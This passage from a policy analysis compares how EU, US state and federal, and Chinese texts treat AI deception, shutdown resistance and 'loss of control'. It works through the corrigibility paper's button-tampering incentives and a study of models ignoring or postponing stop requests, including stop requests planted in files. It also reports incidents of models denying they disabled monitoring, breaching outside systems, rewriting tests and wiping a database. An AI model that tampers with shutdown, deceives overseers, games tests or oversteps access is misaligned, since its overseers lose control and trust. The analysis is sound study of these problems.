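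SB 53 requires evidence that the model misled its developer, that this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The developer holds almost all of this evidence and makes the first decision about whether an incident is reportable. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they would rarely know about one inside a company.

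A definition that depends on a model's intent is probably better suited to an investigation than to a reporting deadline. OpenAI had its own agents, its own logs and the ability to repeat the work, yet ABC News reported that it still had no "satisfying explanation" more than two weeks after discovering the false denial. It was still developing evaluations to find out whether its models tended to evade monitoring. A state official with less access would be unlikely to do better in 15 days. A legislator who wanted prompt reports could require one whenever a model disables its monitoring without permission or makes a false statement about having done so, and leave the question of intent for later.

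## Corrigibility, shutdown and human oversight

An operator who catches a model deceiving people will probably want to switch it off or retrain it. Researchers call a model corrigible if it allows this. Lawmakers have mostly written about the off switch and who may use it.

### Why an agent might resist being switched off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked four things of a corrigible agent:

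- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to fall short of this, because almost any goal is easier to achieve while the agent is still running. For example, an agent might expect 10 points for finishing a job and none if people switch it off first, which they will do half the time. Tampering with the off button would lose it 1 point but reduce the chance of a shutdown to 10%.

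| Option | Chance of finishing | Points for finishing | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Tamper with the button | 90% | 9 | 8.1 |

An agent that maximises its expected points will tamper with the button unless it gets enough points, c, for shutting down when people press it. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c and tampering is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent tampers if c is below 7.75. Soares and colleagues proved that such a threshold always exists when tampering loses the agent some points but makes a shutdown less likely.

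Too large a reward is also dangerous. If the agent could give up 1 point to raise the chance of a shutdown to 90%, it would do so whenever c was above 10.25, and it might misbehave on purpose to get people to press the button. Setting c at 10 removes both incentives here, but the agent is then indifferent to the button and has no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

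"Corrigibility" also argues against simply adding penalties for tampering, which it compares to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. The paper says it is "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". The researchers used the button as a small model of a broader problem. They did not expect anyone to use their techniques to attach literal buttons to real agents, but lawmakers have since taken up literal shutdown buttons.

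### An experiment with 63,000 requests to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models stop when told to. They took recordings of AI agents working on 150 computing tasks, cut each recording off at ten points and inserted one of six requests to stop. They gave these edited recordings to seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

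The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, which involves command-line work. In recorded sessions with real developers, the rate was 1.4%. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

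The main objection to such experiments is that a model may be confused rather than resistant. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this argument about an earlier study, in which some models kept solving maths problems after a warning that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. The models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work. When Google DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that continuing to work would have harmed nobody, so the study is poor evidence that models would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe.

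Some of the results from Biyani and colleagues support the objection. When they removed the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 from zero to 23%. Doubt about who was asking seems to matter a great deal. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the failures with a recorded reason came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, apparently by mistake.

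But confusion about who was asking can't explain all the failures, because 60.8% of those in the same sessions came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that it was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed the request and then postponed because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted". Delaying shutdown to hand in finished work is a mild fault, much less serious than disabling a shutdown button. The benchmark tests didn't run any of the models' commands, so no model could have prevented its own shutdown. The experiment is good evidence about whether models tolerate being stopped, but provides little evidence about whether they would sabotage the means of stopping them.

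A model can also be too obedient. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work, where an attacker might plant them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A law that required models to obey every request to stop would let anyone who could edit a file the model reads stop it.

### Off switches and the people who control them

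ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), lists "AI controllability" as an aspect of trustworthiness, alongside robustness, reliability and resilience. Engineers generally call a system controllable if someone outside it can intervene in how it runs. A lathe with an emergency stop is controllable in this sense, although it has no disposition to cooperate or resist. The standard defines terms, so it doesn't require anyone to build such a stop.

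In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements in only seven. One is the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". The business that uses the system assigns the overseer. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to have the button pressed.

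Recital 73, which is not binding, comes closer to addressing a model that resists oversight, because it calls for constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it probably would not cover an ordinary coding agent.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required that, before training the largest models, developers be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, where the developer controlled them. Developers would also have had to describe when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

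Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu warned that powerful AI systems can "resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The duty in the bill, however, concerns the company's equipment. A company that earns at least $500 million a year from a very large model would have to maintain "a technical capability" to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps, and the company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring the order. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

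The model's own behaviour matters only in the definition of a covered incident. One kind of incident is a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Another is "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the technology. The bill doesn't specify who commits the sabotage, so the clause also covers an employee who, to keep a profitable service running, ignores the instruction. In this respect the clause is broader than corrigibility, which is a property of the AI system alone.

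### A model that stops in tests but not in use

An AI system might obey every stop request before its release, then keep working when a customer asks it to stop. The texts would apply to this case as follows.

| Text | Consequence of the resistance |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The stop must still work, if the system is high-risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer must still be able to shut down every copy it controls, and must report the incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm |
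| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The company must still be able to shut the model down, and must report sabotage or interference within 15 days; the government may order a shutdown |

None of these texts makes a model's resistance to shutdown a violation. If the switch works, the developer has met its duty to provide one, even if the model resisted. This approach is practical because an inspector can test a switch far more easily than predict what a model will do in every situation. But a company could work only on the switch and never find out whether its model resists shutdown.

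The AI Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", much as SB 53 does for deception. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during structured testing and was not a covered incident. The government would reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires "a controlled environment", which the agents had left.

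The government's reading is more sensible, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so that reading is open to dispute. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack, which may explain the gap, but its sponsors have had time to notice it since. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that Lieu cited hacks by rogue agents when he urged Congress to pass the bill this year.

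### Whether an external stop is enough

Engineers have a good argument against having the law address a model's disposition. Perez explains that a model only produces output, which another program has to turn into action. If a model writes a command to delete a log, nothing happens until the program runs it. That program is conventional software, so the operator can revoke its passwords, close its account or cut its connection "whatever the model produces". These steps don't require the model to authenticate a shutdown request, so forged requests are also a much smaller problem.

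This is harder when several companies run parts of the same system. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and halting it at one may not stop activity at another. For example, if the model's provider stops it from producing output, other programs may still carry out instructions the model has already sent. The companies would have to coordinate the shutdown, but they still wouldn't need the model to cooperate.

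The reply fails when a copy of the model is running somewhere the operator can't reach. SB 1047 listed theft and "escape of the model weights" among its safety incidents, but its definition of a full shutdown covered only models and copies "controlled by a developer". A developer could therefore have carried out a full shutdown while a stolen copy kept running on someone else's computers. The drafters could hardly have required more, since no company can switch off a machine it can't reach. The same is true of models with public weights, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the worst result in the experiment. Its developer can't shut down the copies that other people run.

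Corrigibility would help with only some of these copies. A thief is unlikely to ask a stolen model to stop, and could retrain it to ignore its original developer's requests to stop. Corrigibility matters more before a copy escapes, because a model that preserved its programmers' ability to shut it down, as Soares and colleagues wanted, would not copy itself to a machine beyond their control. Good security would also prevent this, but it has to hold against every attempt, and OpenAI's did not hold in July.

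Perez also discusses chips that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. These could stop an escaped copy only if it was running on them and whoever renewed the authorisation knew about the copy. None of the instruments in force that Perez surveyed covers such controls.

### "Harmful" resistance in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice refers to the model's disposition. Its list of propensities includes "harmful resistance to goal modification". The word "harmful" excludes resistance that developers want, such as a model's refusal to abandon its safety rules when a malicious user tries to talk it into doing so. Soares and colleagues did not need the word because their definition covers only correction by a system's own programmers. The Code's phrase doesn't specify who is trying to change the model's goals, so the drafters needed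 another way to exclude resistance to malicious users.

The word also excludes some cases that researchers would consider serious. If engineers retrain a medical model to be more cautious, and it secretly keeps its old approach without hurting any patients, the company could argue that the resistance was harmless. The model is still not corrigible under the 2015 definition. Programmers need to be able to correct a model before anyone knows whether its old goals would cause harm, so a test that depends on harm may come too late.

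But a signatory would be unwise to rely on this argument. The passage on loss of control that Perez quotes from elsewhere in the Code lists "resistance to goal modification" among the possible causes, without the word "harmful". It also mentions people's ability to shut a model down, which the phrase about goals does not cover, since a model could accept any new goal its developers gave it and still avoid being shut down.

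The Code also has the most useful response to a model that stops when told to in tests but not in use. The European Commission's text commits signatories to monitor their models after release and to reassess their safety frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to think the frameworks are no longer adequate. Examples of such grounds include near misses that point to an unacceptable risk, and models that develop "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". A model that had always concealed its resistance would not strictly have changed, but an ignored order to stop could well be a near miss. The signatory would then have to reconsider whether its tests were good enough, even if the off switch had worked.

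## Loss of control

Legislators usually call the dangers that alignment researchers study "loss of control", and most of them have not defined the term. But misalignment is a fault in a model, whereas loss of control happens to people, and either can occur without the other. For example, if a model ignores an order to stop and its operator cuts the power, the model has misbehaved but the operator is still in control.

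### How the phrase took the place of misalignment

Researchers had already linked control closely to alignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control*, which treats control largely as a matter of matching machines' objectives to human values. The paper also notes that in a common division of AI risks into misuse, misalignment and structural risks, the misalignment group is close to what people usually call loss of control.

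The phrase "loss of control" seems to be fairly new as a label. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) reviewed 130 works on where AI progress might lead and found that most never used it. The British government made it one of the two themes of the Bletchley summit in 2023. In California, the experts Governor Newsom convened after his veto mentioned it in their June 2025 report, and SB 53 adopted it that September.

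SB 53's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Of the three, loss of control fits most naturally under malfunctions, so it corresponds to misalignment in the researchers' list.

After that, the phrase spread mostly by copying. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats California's finding, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing one template. New York's legislators copied the incident category that contains the phrase but cut the examples from the finding, so a New York court has even less guidance than a Californian one on what loss of control means.

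Legislators have left no public record of why they preferred the phrase, but it has advantages for them. A law about loss of control doesn't have to specify whose values a model should follow, and nobody has to prove in court that a model has goals. Voters also understand the phrase without an explanation.

Switching to "loss of control" changes which cases count, because the term names an outcome and so covers every cause of it. Stix and colleagues expect loss of control to follow either from misalignment or from what they call pure malfunctions, which they think would still happen occasionally even if someone solved alignment. For example, a model that runs a chemical plant may have the goal its makers intended and still flood a building because a broken sensor shows a full tank as empty.

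The same switch leaves out misaligned systems that people can still stop, such as the coding agent that rewrote its tests. It can also delay a law's effect, because an evaluator can find misalignment months before a model's release, but nobody can report a loss of control until it has happened. The Code of Practice avoids this delay by requiring signatories to assess the risk of losing control, whereas SB 53's reporting duty applies to the event itself.

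### Research definitions and degrees of loss

The *International AI Safety Report* changed its definition of loss of control between editions. The 2025 edition describes AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). In the 2026 edition, regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

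Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether a scenario counts if people could regain control with great difficulty. Under the 2026 wording, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition because it reserves emergency planning for the gravest cases. The paper bases its own classification on whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". It adds that a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction, since people might survive but lose their say over the future.

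In both editions, loss of control requires that *no one* control the system. A stolen model that obeys the thieves does not meet this requirement, because the thieves control it even though its developer no longer does. SB 53 does not specify who must lose control.

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group, and they criticise other writers for discussing its loss without first defining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires:

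- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

People can lose control if any of these fails, but misalignment is a failure of only the last. In the plant with the broken sensor, the control loop fails. The framework is therefore useful for finding out how a loss of control happened. It would be a poor trigger for a legal duty, because its definition depends on whether people get what they want from the world. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have long existed, and a developer could hardly report every time a chatbot kept someone from getting what they wanted.

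*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition that an investigator could apply more easily, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute defines loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or constrain unintended outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. It also grades warnings from 0 to 5. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date".

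Stix and colleagues tried to measure degrees of loss. Among the works they reviewed, they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, but only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate an economic cost. They rated each of the 12 for severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using the formula

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) / log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>).

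The paper prices human extinction at $550 trillion, which scores 100. It calls that end of the scale "strict" loss of control. Anything below about $1.4 billion, which scores 62, is a "deviation". Cases in between are "bounded" losses that people could contain, perhaps at great cost.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the scale contains less information than its two axes suggest. They also chose where to set the lower boundary. They took it from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact. The scale is best used to keep people from calling every case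 of chatbot misbehavior a loss of control.

### The wording in each text

| Text | Wording | Must someone be hurt? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Signatories assess and mitigate the risk |
| SB 53 (California) | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes | Report within 15 days |
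| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Report within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Report within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Loss of control of such model" | No | Report within 72 hours |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Seven alternatives | Only the last mentions harm | Government tests how likely it is |
| China's Framework 3.0 | "Behaviour deviating from expectations" | No | None; it is guidance |

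The New York wording is from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois wording is from an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but Davis Wright Tremaine found that the enacted law closely follows the other two states' definitions. The table's entry for China is the closest equivalent, and it covers models that take permissions they were not given or refuse instructions. The addendum to the previous framework dealt with human control more directly.

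The European Commission's Code describes loss of control as an outcome that "may emerge from" several causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception and power-seeking. All the listed causes concern the model rather than human mistakes, but "may" suggests that other causes count too.

The broadest word in the Code's definition is "reliably". Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. They think the Code's definition covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 definition does not cover it, because regaining control was simple. They make the same argument about a system that cheats to get a high score on a test.

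However, another part of the Code weakens that reading. Under its recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about the list of risks by considering how probable and severe the harm is, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Losing one database is a disaster for its owner but falls well short of that definition, though a widespread tendency to wipe databases might meet it.

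The U.S. Senate's bill, S. 2938, uses the name of an outcome but defines it by behaviour. An AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it does any one of these things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
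- pursues goals other than those they intended;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

None of the seven behaviours requires anyone to have lost control. A system that breaks a minor rule meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario even if it stops as soon as its operator notices. The senators attached harm to humanity only to the unpredictable behaviour, and a court would probably read the definition that way. A developer might still argue that "otherwise" implies that the first six behaviours must also harm humanity, which would make the definition much narrower.

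### The effect of requiring an injury

In California, whether a loss of control is reportable depends much more on what the model is connected to than on how completely people have lost control of it. A model could copy itself onto thousands of computers and defeat every attempt to delete it without causing a reportable loss of control, if nobody was hurt. But if a model steering a warehouse robot broke a worker's toe, that might be reportable, because "bodily injury" has no minimum severity.

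The requirement also limits SB 53's emergency rule. If a critical safety incident is about to kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only after it has killed or injured someone. A developer whose model had escaped and was about to disable a hospital's equipment would have no duty under this rule to warn anyone, unless the event fitted another category. The only category that doesn't require harm covers models that deceive their developer. The developer would probably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

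New York's act and the earlier Illinois text have the same flaw. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, loss of control is an incident whether or not it hurts anyone, so the 24-hour rule would apply in time to be useful.

The injury requirement is reasonable because police, doctors and courts know how to recognise an injury, while nobody yet knows how to recognise a loss of control. If there is no injury, a company can close the case without arguing about what "loss of control" means. The requirement also protects officials from having to deal with many trivial reports. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that legislators narrowed these categories in response to opponents, some of whom may well have worried about having to report every glitch.

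The defence is hard to reconcile with SB 53's stated purpose. According to the law's findings, prompt reporting lets the government respond when models develop advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. Reports that arrive only after an injury are a poor way to learn about such capabilities. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed. It could correctly report zero loss-of-control incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several real organisations' systems.

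### A bug, a coding agent and two sets of intrusions

Four cases show how much the wordings differ. In the first, a programmer introduces an ordinary bug into the software around a frontier model, and a clinic's AI assistant sends every patient two appointment reminders instead of one. The second is the coding agent that made failing tests pass by rewriting the expected results.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity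 tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

The table assumes that each text was in force and covered the company, and that nobody was physically hurt. S. 2938 has no reporting duty, so its column shows only whether the case fits the definition.

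| Case | Reportable under SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315? | Reportable under FRONTIER Act? | Reportable under Code of Practice? | Loss-of-control scenario under S. 2938? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate reminders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | No | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Medicare breach | No | Arguable | Probably | Probably |
| Anthropic intrusions | No | Arguable | Probably | Probably |

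The duplicate reminders fit S. 2938 because the clinic had told the assistant to send only one. The bill covers behaviour contrary to "instruction or programming", so acting against either is enough, even though a lawyer could argue that software with a bug does exactly what its programming makes it do. The coding agent is slightly harder to classify, since it did what its user literally asked and he had set no rule about the tests, but it probably still went beyond the scope he intended.

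California's wording excludes both sets of intrusions because stolen records and compromised servers are not bodily injuries. The Medicare breach would not have been a reportable loss of control even if the portal had been in California.

Whether the companies would have had to report under the FRONTIER Act depends on what "loss of control" means. If it means that a model did something nobody had authorised, both companies would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If it means that people could no longer stop the model, a company that could have ended the run at any moment would have had nothing to report. The bill gives no basis for choosing between these meanings. The companies could not have cited testing as a reason not to report, because the bill exempts behaviour in tests only in its category for deception.

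"Loss of control" describes an outcome, so a regulator who asks about it in the Anthropic cases doesn't have to decide whether the models were misaligned. Anthropic judged that its models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it called the behaviour misaligned. Another company might have blamed the configuration mistake and said that its models were only following instructions. Under either account, the models got into other people's systems.

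The Code would probably require a report in both cases, but for a cybersecurity breach rather than a loss of control. Signatories must report a serious breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The measure isn't limited to breaches in Europe, but a company could argue that an attack on an Australian portal doesn't concern the EU's AI Office. The breach might also be too small to count as serious.

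Three of the four cases fit the description of behaviour deviating from expectations in China's framework fairly well, and the duplicate reminders may too, but the framework doesn't require anyone to report them. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, all four would probably be deviations, because no public information suggests that any of them cost close to $1.4 billion. A scale based on cost is useful for deciding how large an emergency response should be, but it ranks the early warnings lowest.

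### Whether to define the phrase

An undefined phrase can cover events that its drafters did not foresee. A detailed definition written in 2025 might have described a single model resisting its operator, but probably not hundreds of agents exchanging files on a message board while they attacked another company. Courts routinely interpret undefined words by their ordinary meaning, their context and the law's purpose. SB 53 provides some context by including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one kind of catastrophic risk. Courts have also long applied negligence law's duty of "reasonable care", which no legislature has ever fully defined.

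Courts worked out what reasonable care means in negligence law because injured people brought thousands of lawsuits. New York's act says the attorney general may sue over a missing report, but it gives no one else a right to do so. California and New York also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. If a developer decides that an event was not a loss of control, there will usually be no report, no lawsuit and no precedent. In practice, developers decide what the phrase means, and each can decide differently without the others knowing.

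If a case did reach court, the judge would find no settled technical meaning of "loss of control" to borrow. Stix and colleagues found that in other industries it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, a runaway nuclear reaction or a missing radioactive source. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. The Medicare breach might qualify in that last sense, but only as the government's loss of control over its data. The FRONTIER Act also allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and a judge may hesitate to impose that on a company that guessed wrong about an undefined phrase.

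S. 2938 gives developers much better notice of what it covers, and they could easily recognise most of the seven behaviours. But it does so by covering almost everything, including the duplicate reminders. That is tolerable in a bill that uses the definition only to guide government testing, since testers can ignore trivial failures. The same definition would be a serious problem in a law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and American drafters copy definitions so freely that it could easily end up in one.

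The long list also omits gradual loss of control. Chin and colleagues discuss research on how people might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer influence the results. Every system involved could follow its instructions, stay within its intended scope and behave predictably. None of the seven alternatives would then apply, but the Code's phrase about humans losing the ability to direct a model arguably would still apply.

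To keep its definitions current, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider, among other things, how simple each definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

These are good questions to ask about "loss of control", but the review leaves out that term, which nobody has defined. It covers the terms that are already the most exact because they depend on computing power and revenue. The department can only make recommendations. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

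New York has a better arrangement. From 2028, the office that administers its act must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to any part of the act. The office may also adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", which probably lets it explain what a loss of control is. The earlier Illinois text calls for similar recommendations from 2029.

The most workable solution is probably to leave the definition open and add a short list of events that always count as loss of control. The list could include a model entering a computer system without the system owner's permission, continuing to run after an authorised order to stop, or copying itself to a machine its developer cannot access. An engineer can usually establish such facts from logs within a few days, without having to infer the model's goals. The list would cover the Medicare and Anthropic incidents but not the duplicate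 reminders or the coding agent, and officials could revise it as models change.

Such a list would lead to its own disputes, such as whether an AI agent has permission to use a website that anyone can visit. It would also do little in New York by itself, because the act would still require death or bodily injury, and the office cannot remove that condition by rule. The office could, however, require developers to send it more safety information than the act lists, and could use that power to ask about uncontrolled models that have not yet hurt anyone.

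## Whether the wording changed what developers must do

A vague definition of loss of control matters little to a developer if no duty depends on it. The main duties in Europe and the United States are to assess powerful models, reduce their risks, report incidents and, in some places, submit to an outside audit. Comparing these duties text by text shows how much they depend on the alignment terms.

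### The duties side by side

The table covers companies that develop the most powerful models. In the American texts, only large developers have to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit, but smaller ones must still report incidents.

| Text and status | Assess capabilities? | Assess propensities? | Test mitigations? | Report incidents? | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | Yes, when evaluating systemic risk | Not named | Must mitigate risks; no detail on testing | Yes | No |
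| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Must describe them; may not have to test them | Yes | Within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators usually test the model |
| SB 53 (binding) | Yes, under a published framework | Not named | Framework must cover it | Within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | Yes, under a published framework | Not named | Framework must cover it | Within 72 hours | No |
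| SB 315 (binding from January 2027) | Yes, under a published framework | None apparent | Framework must cover mitigations | Within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, under a published framework | Not named | Framework must cover it | Within 72 hours | Every year, plus licensed assessors for the largest companies |

Illinois companies get an extra year for part of this because the framework duty in SB 315 begins in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties.

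The entries under "outside audit" cover quite different work. Illinois's law is the first in the country to require yearly third-party compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. These auditors compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework, so a company that didn't promise to test its model's tendencies can pass without testing them.

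The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would go further and judge whether the framework is adequate. They would report at least every six months on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Code's outside evaluators test the model. A signatory can do without them if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

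Small changes to nontechnical words can also change what developers must do. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA archived, a framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds and mitigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. The New York State Legislature copied the list but requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" each subject. A one-line refusal would be harder to defend as a detailed description, so New York's wording changes the duty slightly.

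The U.S. House of Representatives bill also omits, apparently by accident, SB 53's separate item on applying mitigations after a company has assessed its model. The bill later tells developers to review "such mitigation", but the list's only earlier mention of mitigation is a general phrase about best practices for "risk mitigation". A framework must still cover mitigation by definition, so a court would probably fill the gap.

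The Code and SB 53 differ most in what a developer must do when an assessment goes badly. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule, but it does require a company to comply with its own framework, and most frameworks promise some response. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore slightly overstates the difference when it says that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a released model has no duty under SB 53 to mitigate it "in any way". Still, the company can amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

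### Capability thresholds and propensities

SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for deciding whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The RAISE Act uses the same wording, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same wording. None of the three mentions propensities. The Code lists fourteen kinds of capability and ten propensities, including misalignment, as possible sources of systemic risk.

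The contrast is weaker than it appears from the lists. The Code's risk tiers, which signatories use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, must also be defined by capabilities, while propensities are optional. The Code's list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation, so a signatory could define a tier for loss of control by capabilities alone.

The Code does have one requirement about propensities that isn't weakened by an "and/or". Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that includes a high-level description of the model's "architecture, capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Affordances are features of the model's setting, such as its access to tools. The signatory must also update the report if the model's propensities change materially in a way that undermines the case for releasing it. A company that had never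 looked at its model's propensities would have trouble writing that description or knowing when to revise it, although a few sentences based on general impressions might satisfy the wording.

The Code also requires evaluators to elicit propensities, but the drafters seem to have stretched a concept that fits capabilities better. The European Commission text defines elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities and other features, so that evaluators can measure their full range. This makes sense for capabilities. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can design a virus should give it good tools and several attempts, since an attacker would do the same.

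An enhanced propensity is harder to interpret. With enough further training, an engineer can make almost any model lie, but that doesn't show how often the model lies in ordinary use. Even a small change, such as giving a harmful tool an innocuous name, made o4-mini far more likely to choose that tool in the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues. The rates with and without that name both describe the model's propensity, and the definition of elicitation favours the higher one. The Code elsewhere requires evaluators to match the way people are expected to use the model, so the most sensible reading is that they should look for the worst behaviour in realistic conditions. A test useful to a regulator would also report the ordinary rate.

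### Complying without measuring alignment

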